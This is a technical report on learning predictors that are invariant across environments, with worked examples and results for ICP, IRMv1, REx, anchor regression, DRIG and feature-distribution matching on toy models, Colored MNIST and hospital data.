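| X1 | Weight 1, error variance 10 | Weight 1, error variance 10 | Survives |
| X2 | Weight 0.952, error variance 0.952 | Weight 0.968, error variance 0.968 | Rejected |
| X1 and X2 | Weights 0.09 and 0.91, error variance 0.91 | Weights 0.09 and 0.91, error variance 0.91 | Survives |

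X1 is the only variable in both surviving subsets, so ICP correctly reports X1 as the cause.

The procedure comes with a guarantee. If each test rejects a truly invariant subset with probability at most α, then the reported set $\hat S$ satisfies

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds because the true set $S^*$ is one of the subsets tested and passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the intersection of all passing subsets contains only members of $S^*$, regardless of errors in the other tests.

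The guarantee rules out false causes, but ICP can still miss real ones. With a single environment, ICP has nothing to compare, so the empty subset survives and ICP reports no causes. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes the same outcome when environments differ too little, because many subsets survive and their overlap is small or empty. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can find all the causes in a linear Gaussian model if, for example, a separate experiment sets each input variable alone to a value other than its usual mean.

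ICP can also be applied to real data from experiments that knock out genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the empty subset failed the test. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W. These two tests alone imply that ICP will report either YPL273W or nothing.

In the table, a subset containing an effect of Y also survived. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) explains when this happens. If the environments vary enough, a subset is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of Y and nothing that Y affects. The variation must meet two conditions. Each subset that omits a direct cause must fail to be invariant under some change between environments, and so must each subset that includes an effect. The example meets the first condition but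 not the second, since nothing disturbs the link from Y to X2. Even when both conditions hold, adding an irrelevant variable to the direct causes leaves the subset invariant, so the direct causes are the smallest invariant subset but not the only one.

ICP is hard to apply to photographs or text because it searches over subsets of the input variables. Twenty variables have more than a million subsets, and a small image has hundreds of pixels. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that even deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant linear predictor is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. The tests for invariance can also be unreliable. Patel tried two natural designs for a nonlinear version, and they rejected truly invariant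 subsets 49% and 100% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

A more basic problem for images is that ICP assumes the causes are among the measured variables. A cow's shape is a complicated function of many pixels rather than any subset of them. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, considers this the most important problem.

### The IRM constraint

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns such a function instead of selecting variables. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as a constrained problem:

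$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for all }e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

The constraint means that refitting the classifier to any one environment alone would not improve its predictions in that environment. A predictor that satisfies the constraint is called invariant, and IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk.

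In the cow example, suppose Φ encodes only the background. An animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. The best classifier therefore outputs different probabilities in the two countries, which violates the constraint. If Φ encodes only the shape, the best classifier outputs 0.75 in both countries, so the constraint holds.

The choice of loss matters here. If the loss counted only right and wrong answers, "grass means cow" would be the best use of the background in both countries, and the constraint would not exclude it. With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), the best prediction is the average label given the features. The constraint then says that this average must agree wherever the same feature value h occurs in two environments:

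$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

ICP requires the whole distribution of Y given the features to agree, and not just its average. For yes–no labels the two conditions coincide, but for numerical targets IRM's is weaker. That can be an advantage, as the main example of Arjovsky and colleagues shows. It has the same three variables as before, but now the noise in Y changes along with the variance of X1:

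$$X_1\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s),\qquad Y=X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,s),\qquad X_2=Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. Regressing Y on X1 gives a weight of 1 in both, but the error variance is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. ICP therefore rejects X1. It also rejects the other three subsets, so it finds no causes. IRM can accept X1 because the average of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments.

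IRM is less conservative than ICP in another respect. In the earlier table, the regression on X1 and X2 together was invariant and much more accurate than the regression on X1 alone. IRM would therefore choose the joint regression, which puts a weight of 0.91 on X2, whereas ICP keeps only the variables that appear in every surviving subset. If the link between Y and X2 later changed, IRM's predictor would fail.

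### From the constraint to IRMv1

The constraint contains a separate optimisation for every environment, and training would have to repeat all of them whenever Φ changes. To get an objective that ordinary gradient descent can handle, Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)\Big]$$

D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much this counts.

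The next step is to choose D. For a linear classifier and squared error, the optimal weights in environment e have a formula:

$$w_\Phi^e=\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$$

The obvious measure, the squared distance between w and these weights, works badly with gradient descent. Suppose the features are X1 and cX2, where c controls how strongly the representation contains X2, and w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is always X1. In the environment with s = 10, the optimal weights are 1/11 and 10/(11c), so the second weight grows as c shrinks. The squared distance is 1.65 at c = 1, 83.5 at c = 0.1 and 8,265 at c = 0.01, but 0 at c = 0, where X2 has disappeared. Because the distance rises as c approaches 0, gradient descent would move c away from 0, which is the right answer.

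Removing the matrix inverse solves this. The optimal weights satisfy $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w=\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, so D can measure how badly w violates this equation:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\,\big\|^2$$

In the same example this equals 100c², which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

Training can still shrink the penalty without changing any predictions. For example, dividing all the features by 10 and multiplying w by 10 makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Fixing w at a constant value and training only Φ prevents this. It doesn't restrict which predictors can be learned, because Φ can absorb any rescaling.

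It might seem that w still needs one entry per feature. For linear predictors, though, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number is enough. Let v be the weight vector of the whole predictor. With convex losses, v splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0\quad\text{for every }e$$

The left side is the rate at which the risk changes when we multiply the whole predictor by a number close to 1. So Φ can output the prediction itself, and w can be the fixed number 1.0. Writing the penalty as a derivative also makes it usable with other losses. The result is IRMv1:

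$$\min_\Phi\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Training never changes w. The gradient only measures whether scaling all the predictions in environment e slightly up or down would reduce the loss there. If the background classifier is too confident in one country and not confident enough in the other, both gradients are nonzero and the penalty grows.

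This check is much weaker than the original constraint. A nonlinear predictor can pass it even when the average label for a given output differs between environments. A predictor that always outputs zero also passes, and only the risk term penalizes it. The penalty is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

Squaring a gradient estimated from a small batch gives too large a result on average, because the noise is squared too. Multiplying the gradients from two independent batches avoids this bias. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which looks for directions inside language models that represent concepts, uses this form of IRMv1 as a baseline. It splits each environment's examples into two halves, starts with a penalty weight of 1, and restarts the optimiser when it later raises the weight to its final value.

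### Solving the three-variable example

For a predictor of the form aX1 + bX2, the expected squared error in the environment with noise variance s is

$$R_s(a,b)=s\big[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\big]+b^2$$

ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments minimises this for the average value, s = 15, which gives a = 0.0625 and b = 0.9375. The predictor relies mostly on X2 because X2 differs from Y by noise of variance 1, whereas X1 differs from Y by noise of variance 10 or 20.

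Group DRO with the two environments as groups does slightly worse. The error is larger at s = 20 for every useful predictor, so group DRO fits that environment alone and gets a = 0.048 and b = 0.952. Any other weighting of the environments gives a b between 0.909 and 0.952, far from the b = 0 that would remove X2.

For IRMv1, the gradient inside the penalty is

$$2\Big[s\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2\Big]$$

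The expression in square brackets is linear in s, so if it is zero at both s = 10 and s = 20, its intercept b² and its slope must both be zero. Then b = 0 and a² = a, so a is either 0 or 1. Predicting zero (a = 0) gives a total training error of 60, and predicting X1 (a = 1) gives 30, so IRM selects X1. With only one environment, an ellipse of (a, b) values would satisfy the condition, including that environment's ordinary regression coefficients.

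The argument does not depend on the values 10 and 20. In this model, a predictor that is invariant at any two noise levels is invariant at all of them, so IRM can extrapolate, while group DRO only interpolates. Theorems that apply beyond this model require many more conditions.

If X2 becomes −Y plus noise in a new environment with s = 10, the squared error of the ERM solution is about 73.6, compared with 10 for predicting Y from X1 alone.

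### The price of invariance

In training, however, ERM has the lower squared error, 1.875 summed over the two environments compared with 30 for X1. The penalty is zero for X1 and about 0.687 for the ERM solution. When the penalty is weighted by λ and added to the squared error, X1 has the lower total only if λ exceeds the difference in squared error divided by the difference in penalty, which is 28.125/0.687, or about 41.

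Even then, X1 does not minimize the objective, because predictors between the two solutions achieve lower values than either. The table shows the best predictor for several values of λ.

| Method | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Summed training error | Error after X2 reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 73.6 |
| Group DRO over environments | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 75.3 |
| IRMv1, λ = 41 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 7.1 | 34.4 |
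| IRMv1, λ = 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 26.9 | 11.2 |
| IRM (exact constraint) | 1 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

The weight on X2, b, falls slowly as λ increases. When b is small, using X2 reduces the training error in proportion to b, but the smallest possible penalty grows only with the fourth power of b. Halving b therefore takes a λ roughly eight times as large, and no finite λ brings b to zero. This may help explain why published values of λ are so high. The sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

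Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, find similar behaviour in a small two-layer model, where a feature's influence is the product of two weights. If a penalty's leading term is fourth-order in those weights, as it is for IRMv1, raising λ gradually shrinks a shortcut but never removes it completely. A penalty with a second-order term can remove the shortcut completely at a finite λ. It can do this while keeping a stable feature if λ is not too high and the stable feature predicts well enough relative to how much it varies between environments.

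Whether invariance is worth the lost accuracy depends on where the model will be used. Gu and colleagues imagine two training environments. In the first, 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, and in the second, both figures are 70%. An invariant model ignores the background because its reliability varies between environments. That is best where every cow stands on sand. But wherever more than half the animals stand on their usual background, a model that also uses the background could be more accurate. Gu and colleagues therefore propose a softer penalty, with a setting that moves the model continuously from the most accurate solution on the training data to the invariant one. A developer who expects only mild changes can choose a setting in between.

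### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on simulated data like the three-variable example, but with ten causes and ten effects. Some versions had hidden common causes, or mixed the inputs so that no single variable was a cause. In most versions IRMv1 estimated the true weights far more accurately than ERM. It also did better than ICP, which tended to reject most variables, including true causes.

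Their second test became the standard illustration of IRM. Colored MNIST turns the MNIST digits into a task with two labels and a planted spurious feature:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%.
3. Colour the image red if the label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the wrong colour with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

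The flipped labels are essential because, without them, the digit would predict the label perfectly, and a model that recognised digits well would gain nothing from using the colour. Because of the flips, a model that predicts from the digit alone is right at most 75% of the time in any environment. A model that predicts from the colour alone is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. These are the same numbers as in the cow example, with colour in place of background and digit in place of shape.

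A small neural network produced these accuracies, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM did far worse than guessing once the colours reversed. Its training accuracy also exceeds 85%, the most that colour and digit allow on the pooled data, so the network must have memorised some individual images with unusual labels. IRMv1's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test. It came within about six points of a network that never had access to the colour, although no one had specified colour as the feature to ignore.

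The IRMv1 network was not fully invariant. Its accuracy still dropped by four points between training and test. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the true frequency of the label against the network's output, the frequencies differed between environments at the most extreme outputs. They suspect that too few examples have such outputs to estimate the small differences between environments.

IRM's result on Colored MNIST also took a lot of tuning. *Fishr* (2021) lists the settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials. The penalty weight was about 91,257, and it took full effect only after 190 training steps. Such a search needs data to compare the trials, and under fair tuning IRM's advantage largely disappears.

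In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) extended the design to language by planting shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one version, they inserted a word that matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test data. In a second, a hidden common cause linked the shortcut to the label. In a third, they selected texts so that an existing feature correlated with the label. They kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so ERM and IRMv1 differed only in the objective.

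On new data like the training data, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ERM. When the shortcut reversed, it was more accurate in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. However, a complete reversal is the most favourable test for IRM, and the environments differed in exactly the shortcut being tested. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier experiments on sentence pairs, where IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and more when researchers built them to differ in a known bias.

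### One dataset, two kinds of shift

As with the cow pictures, whether Colored MNIST belongs to case (a) or case (b) depends on the labels available in training. If each image is marked only with its environment, the shift is case (b), and group DRO over the environments would favour predicting from the colour over predicting from the digit.

If someone also records the colour of each image, the shift becomes case (a), with one group for each combination of label and colour. The colour depends only on the label, so red images with the label 0, for example, have the same distribution in all three environments, as group DRO's guarantee requires. The two groups with the wrong colour make up 15% of the training data, or about 7,500 of the 50,000 images, so they aren't small either.

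Later versions of the dataset often include examples of the test condition in training. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) adds a small third training group that reverses the correlation, so the colour indicates the wrong label for 90% of its images. A form of DRO that received no group labels still got only 10% of that group right, the accuracy it would get by predicting from colour alone. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) uses all ten digits and ten colours. Every combination appears in training, and the test set differs only in making the 100 combinations equally common. A high score on either version shows that a method can perform well on groups it has examples of, but not that it can extrapolate to a reversal absent from the training data.

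## Extrapolating the differences between environments

IRM uses the differences between environments to decide which features to drop. Other methods for case (b) extrapolate those differences to predict how new environments may differ. For example, if cows stood on grass less often in one country than in another, the link between cows and grass may weaken further elsewhere, or reverse. How well these methods work depends on what they extrapolate.

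### Risk extrapolation

Group DRO considers mixtures of the training environments, with weights between 0 and 1. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) also allows negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. It calls this approach risk extrapolation (REx).

In the cow example, a weight of 8 on the first country and −7 on the second gives a share of cows on grass of 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. This is the share in the third country, which no ordinary mixture of the first two could reach. Weights of 9 and −8 give 0%, and anything more extreme would require a negative number of cows on grass. REx may include such impossible distributions in its uncertainty set.

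Write $q_e$ for the weight on environment e. With m environments and a minimum weight $q_{\min}$, the extrapolated worst risk is

$$\max_{q}\;\big[q_1R^1(f)+\dots+q_mR^m(f)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_1+\dots+q_m=1\ \text{ and every }\ q_e\ge q_{\min}$$

The sum is largest when every environment except the worst gets the minimum weight. The worst one then gets $1-(m-1)q_{\min}$, so the objective becomes

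$$(1-m\,q_{\min})\,\max_e R^e(f)+q_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^m R^e(f)$$

Suppose the risks in two environments are 0.2 and 0.4 and the minimum weight is −1. The worse environment gets a weight of 2, and the extrapolated risk is 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. A minimum weight of 0 gives group DRO, which minimizes the worst risk, here 0.4.

The background rule has errors of 20% and 10% in the two training countries, and the shape rule has an error of 25% in both. Because the shape rule's errors are equal, extrapolation leaves its error at 25%, but it raises the background rule's error by 10 points for each unit of negative weight. REx therefore selects the shape rule once the minimum weight is below −0.5, even though that rule has a higher error in both training countries.

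Krueger and colleagues found a second version, V-REx, simpler and more stable to train. It penalises the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_{e=1}^m R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big)$$

With two environments, the minimax version in effect penalizes the absolute difference between the risks, while V-REx penalizes the squared difference. The minimax version approaches a strict requirement of equal risks as the minimum weight falls, and V-REx does so as β grows.

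On Colored MNIST, with the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRMv1, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy after the colours reversed, and the minimax version reached 66.1%. IRMv1 reached 66.9%, and group DRO over the environments reached only 22.3%.

REx did better than IRM when the environments also differed in how common certain digits or shades of colour were, but it needed the right settings. In a random search over 340 settings at some of the strongest imbalances, IRM never beat guessing, while V-REx did so in 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, depending on the type of imbalance. REx's penalty, like group DRO, has almost no effect once a network has memorised its training examples.

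### When some environments are noisier

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks across environments can be enough to identify the causes of the label in a linear model. The inputs must include all of these causes, the environments must come from interventions on the inputs, and the noise in the label must be the same in every environment. Each input must also be fixed at three different values, each in a separate environment. If the predictor gives an input the wrong weight, the predictor's squared error is a quadratic function of the input's fixed value. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so the three errors cannot all be equal.

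The three-variable example from the discussion of IRM, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, violates the condition on noise because the noise in Y has variance s = 10 in one environment and s = 20 in the other. In the squared error of the predictor aX1 + bX2, s appears only as a multiplier of the sum (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)². The error is therefore the same in both environments only if this sum is zero, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. This predictor uses X2 alone and has an error of 1 in both environments. Predicting from the cause X1 gives errors of 10 and 20, which have a variance of 25.

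A strong variance penalty therefore makes the model rely on the spurious feature, X2. ERM puts a weight of 0.94 on X2. V-REx raises this to 0.97 at β = 1,000, and the weight approaches 1 as β grows. If X2 becomes −Y plus noise in an environment with s = 10, predicting from X2 alone gives an error of 81, compared with 73.6 for ERM and 10 for X1 alone.

The result depends on which part of the system varies. The table shows the predictor with the lowest error among those with equal risks. The noise variances are 10 in X1, 10 in Y and 1 in X2, except where one of them varies.

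| What varies between environments | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X1 only | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Noise in Y only | 0 | 1 |
| Noise in X2 only | 1 | 0 |

REx removes X2 only in the last row, where the link between Y and X2 varies. In the original example, that link is the same in both environments and only s changes. Extrapolating that change leads to environments with s = 50 or s = 100, where predicting Y from X2 still gives an error of 1, while predicting it from X1 gives an error of 50 or 100. X2 is therefore the right choice if s keeps growing, but it would be a bad choice if the link between Y and X2 reversed.

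Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in the simulations that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM. When the noise in the label varied, the squared error of the estimated weights on non-causal variables reached 19.2 for REx in one setting, compared with 0.10 for IRM. When the noise in the effects varied instead, both methods had errors below 0.01.

They tried to correct for this by subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk, but this did not work. In the three-variable example, subtracting the noise variance s would lead the model to use X1, but a developer would have to know how noisy the label is in each environment. A hospital that treats more complicated patients may have a higher error even with the best possible model, so equalising risk across hospitals could mean making predictions worse for the other hospitals' patients.

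### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, extrapolate shifts in the variables instead of differences in risk. An anchor is a recorded variable, such as the hospital, the year or the laboratory batch, that may influence the inputs and the label but that neither of them influences. When the anchor is the environment, the method chooses the coefficients b of a linear predictor to minimise

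$$\sum_e\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i^\top b)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big]$$

where $\bar r_e$ is the average residual (label minus prediction) in environment e and $n_e$ is its number of examples. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises predictors that are systematically too high in one environment and too low in another. Unlike REx, the penalty allows one environment to be noisier than another, because noisy residuals can still average zero.

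The guarantee applies to a linear model in which the anchors A shift the inputs, the label or hidden variables by fixed amounts per unit. Write r for the residual, M for the matrix of those amounts and v for a new shift. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[r\mid A]^2\big]=\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v[r^2]$$

$$C^\gamma=\big\{v: vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\big\}$$

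The left side of the first equation is the population form of the objective, and the right side is the worst error over a set of shifts. The set includes only shifts in directions in which the anchors already move the variables, and in each direction the shifts can be up to √γ times the typical size in training.

Their worked example has one input. X and Y could be the activity of two genes, H that of an unmeasured gene that affects both, and A a laboratory batch equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability:

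$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$$

The hidden variable and both noise terms have variance 1. If a new laboratory replaces A with a fixed shift t, the predictor bX has squared error

$$(1-b)^2(t^2+1)+(3-b)^2+1$$

Anchor regression minimises this expression with t² = γ, which gives b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). So b is 1.67 for least squares (γ = 1) and 1.29 for γ = 5. As γ grows, b approaches 1, the causal effect of X on Y.

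| Shift in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. In this example, anchor regression continues to have lower error than the causal effect until the shift reaches about 3.5. The causal effect has the same error for every shift in X, so it is the better choice only when shifts are large.

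Anchor regression gives no protection in the three-variable example. All the variables average zero in both environments, so every linear predictor has an average residual of zero. The penalty is therefore zero, and the method gives the least-squares solution.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the method to shifts in variance. Their objective, DRIG, adds γ times the average excess of the environments' risks over the lowest one:

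$$\min_e R^e(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\Big(R^e(b)-\min_{e'}R^{e'}(b)\Big)$$

The weights $\omega_e$ sum to 1. The guarantee requires a reference environment whose noise is no larger than that of any other environment in any direction. With two equally weighted environments and γ ≥ 2, DRIG is the same as minimax REx with a minimum weight of 1 − γ/2. It therefore also moves towards X2 in the three-variable example as γ grows.

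### New directions and real hospitals

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study shifts in directions that never appeared in training, using a linear model with a known limit on the size of the causal coefficients. The training data leave part of the causal effect undetermined, and even the best predictor's worst-case error grows in proportion to the squared size of the new shift. For large new shifts, the best predictor gives no weight to the new directions. Anchor regression generally keeps some weight there, so its error grows faster. If the whole shift is new, anchor regression's error grows at the same rate as that of least squares.

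They compared methods on 28 gene-prediction problems. Each training set combined ordinary cells with cells in which one gene had been knocked out. Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test cells had the same gene knocked out. As the share of cells with other knockouts rose, these methods fell further behind an estimator that allowed for unseen directions. The other knockouts are case (c) in this report.

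Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied the method to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents, using the database as the anchor. They also tested a new version built on decision trees. When predicting creatinine (a measure of kidney function) 24 hours ahead, this version reduced squared error by about 1% on four unseen databases and about 3% on data from a Chinese children's hospital.

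To judge whether such gains matter, Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from scratch. For some databases, anchor regression roughly doubled that number. But for the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched one trained on all the external data.

The theory fitted these data only partly. It implies equal noise in every environment, but the error varied between databases far more than anchor regression changed it. Choosing γ was also hard, because it was impossible to tell from the held-out databases how much larger the next shift would be. Holding out one training database at a time usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which suited hospitals similar to the training ones but was too small for the most unusual ones.

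### Matching feature distributions

A different family of methods trains the features to be similarly distributed in every environment. CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between environments in the features' covariances and, in some versions, their means. Adversarial training uses one network to extract features and a second to predict from them which environment an example came from. The first network is trained to make the second fail.

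IRM requires the relation between features and label to be the same in every environment, whereas these methods require the distribution of features to be the same. In the cow example, half of the pictures from each country show grass, but the link between grass and cows differs. Because the distribution of backgrounds already matches, the penalty does not discourage the model from using the background.

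Matching can also remove useful features. In the hospital data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH showed pneumonia. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share r of patients at both. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two pneumonia rates and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ for the error rates. The error at each hospital is at least the gap between r and the true rate, so

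$$\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2\;\ge\;|p_1-r|+|r-p_2|\;\ge\;|p_1-p_2|$$

The two error rates must add up to at least 33 percentage points, whatever r is. A perfect pneumonia detector would fail the matching test, because it would flag a far larger share of patients at Mount Sinai than at NIH.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general lower bound on the combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) points out that closer matching raises this bound when label frequencies differ. The trade-off is not specific to one algorithm. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that when label and environment are related, it may be impossible to keep all information about the label while removing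 all information about the environment.

Matching can fail even when the environments have equal label frequencies. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give an example with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 0 in one environment and from 1 to 2 in the other. The label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere, so a single rule is perfect in both. Moving the first set of inputs up by 1 and the second down by 1 makes the distributions identical, but the labels are then opposite at every point. Any classifier applied to the moved inputs has error rates in the two environments that add up to 100%. The problem would be visible during training with labels from both environments, but in domain adaptation the second environment has none.

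A strong penalty can reduce accuracy more than invariance requires. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, simulated two environments and increased the penalty until a classifier could no longer tell the environments apart. Accuracy in predicting the label fell to 54.2%, close to chance. But one of their three inputs did not depend on the environment, and a simple threshold on it would be right about 69% of the time.

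Some methods instead match the features within each label. This allows label frequencies to differ between environments. In the cow example, it also excludes the background, because the share of cows on grass differs between the two countries. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, show that the right kind of matching depends on how the data arise. They assume that the label and a spurious factor share an unmeasured cause, which varies between environments.

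| Example | What stays the same across environments |
|---|---|
| An eye disease changes a retinal photo, and so does the lighting in the clinic | Distribution of the stable features within each label |
| Readers judge whether a product review is helpful, and the writer's mood affects its tone | Overall distribution of the stable features |
| A model predicts disease from tests that reflect its causes and effects, and patient demographics affect both | Distribution of the label given the stable features |

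Only the second example justifies CORAL or ordinary adversarial training. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for situations like the third. A developer has to decide which description fits before choosing the penalty.

### Coverage of case (b)

Each method handles some changes in a correlation that varied during training. The last column shows each method's result in the three-variable example, where the link between Y and X2 was constant during training.

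| Method | Part of case (b) it covers | Three-variable example |
|---|---|---|
| REx | Stronger changes, including reversals, along the differences between training environments, if the label is equally noisy in all of them | Keeps X2, drops X1 |
| Anchor regression | Larger shifts in averages, up to a chosen strength, in directions the anchors moved, if relations are linear | Same as least squares |
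| DRIG | The same for shifts in variance as well, if a reference environment has the least noise | Moves towards X2 |
| CORAL and adversarial matching | Changes in features whose overall distribution varied in training, if label frequencies are constant | Drops both under full matching |
| Matching within each label | Changes in features whose distribution within a label varied in training | Keeps X2, drops X1 |

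## When invariance in training carries over to new environments

In the three-variable example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, every predictor that was invariant at two noise levels was invariant at all of them. IRM relies on something similar in general, because it can check invariance only in the training environments. The argument for expecting low error elsewhere has four premises:

1. Some relation between the input and the label is the same in every environment the model may meet.
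2. The training environments differ enough to expose every spurious feature.
3. The objective that people use in practice selects the stable relation.
4. Optimisation finds the minimum of that objective.

### Which environments count

Arjovsky and colleagues define the set of all environments in causal terms. A change to the system produces a permitted environment if it creates no causal loops, leaves the average of Y given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of Y around that average within a finite range. Over this set, a predictor is invariant exactly when it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, which is exactly when it predicts Y from Y's direct causes alone. The first premise is then true by definition, but whether real hospitals or cameras differ only in permitted ways remains an open question.

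It is hard to say what the direct causes of a label are in a photograph. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition that doesn't mention causes. Let h(X) be a feature for which the distribution of Y given h(X) is the same in every environment. Predicting from h(X) has the lowest worst-case risk if, for every environment e, the set also contains a modified version ẽ in which the rest of the input adds no information:

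$$p(Y\mid X,\tilde e)=p(Y\mid h(X),\tilde e)$$

One example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A studio could reproduce the wind and the lighting in front of a green screen, so that the dog looks the same but the background no longer helps identify it. In the cow example, the set of environments would need to include a country where half the cows and half the camels stand on grass. No predictor can do better there than one that uses the animal's shape, and that predictor works equally well everywhere else, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk.

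The result therefore depends on how large the set of environments is. If it contains only pictures of animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps, and ignoring it lowers accuracy with no benefit. If it includes an environment in complete darkness, every picture from that environment is black, and even the animal's appearance no longer has a stable relation to the label.

### How many environments?

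Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance carries over in a linear setting. They assume

$$Y^e=\gamma\cdot Z_1^e+N^e,\qquad X^e=S(Z_1^e,Z_2^e)$$

where $Z_1$ holds the stable hidden variables and $Z_2$ the others. The noise N averages zero and is independent of $Z_1$, but it may be correlated with $Z_2$. The matrix S mixes everything into d observed inputs, from which it must be possible to recover $Z_1$. Suppose the learned representation is linear and has rank r, meaning that it outputs r independent features. If there are more than

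$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and they lie in "general position", then any predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all permitted environments.

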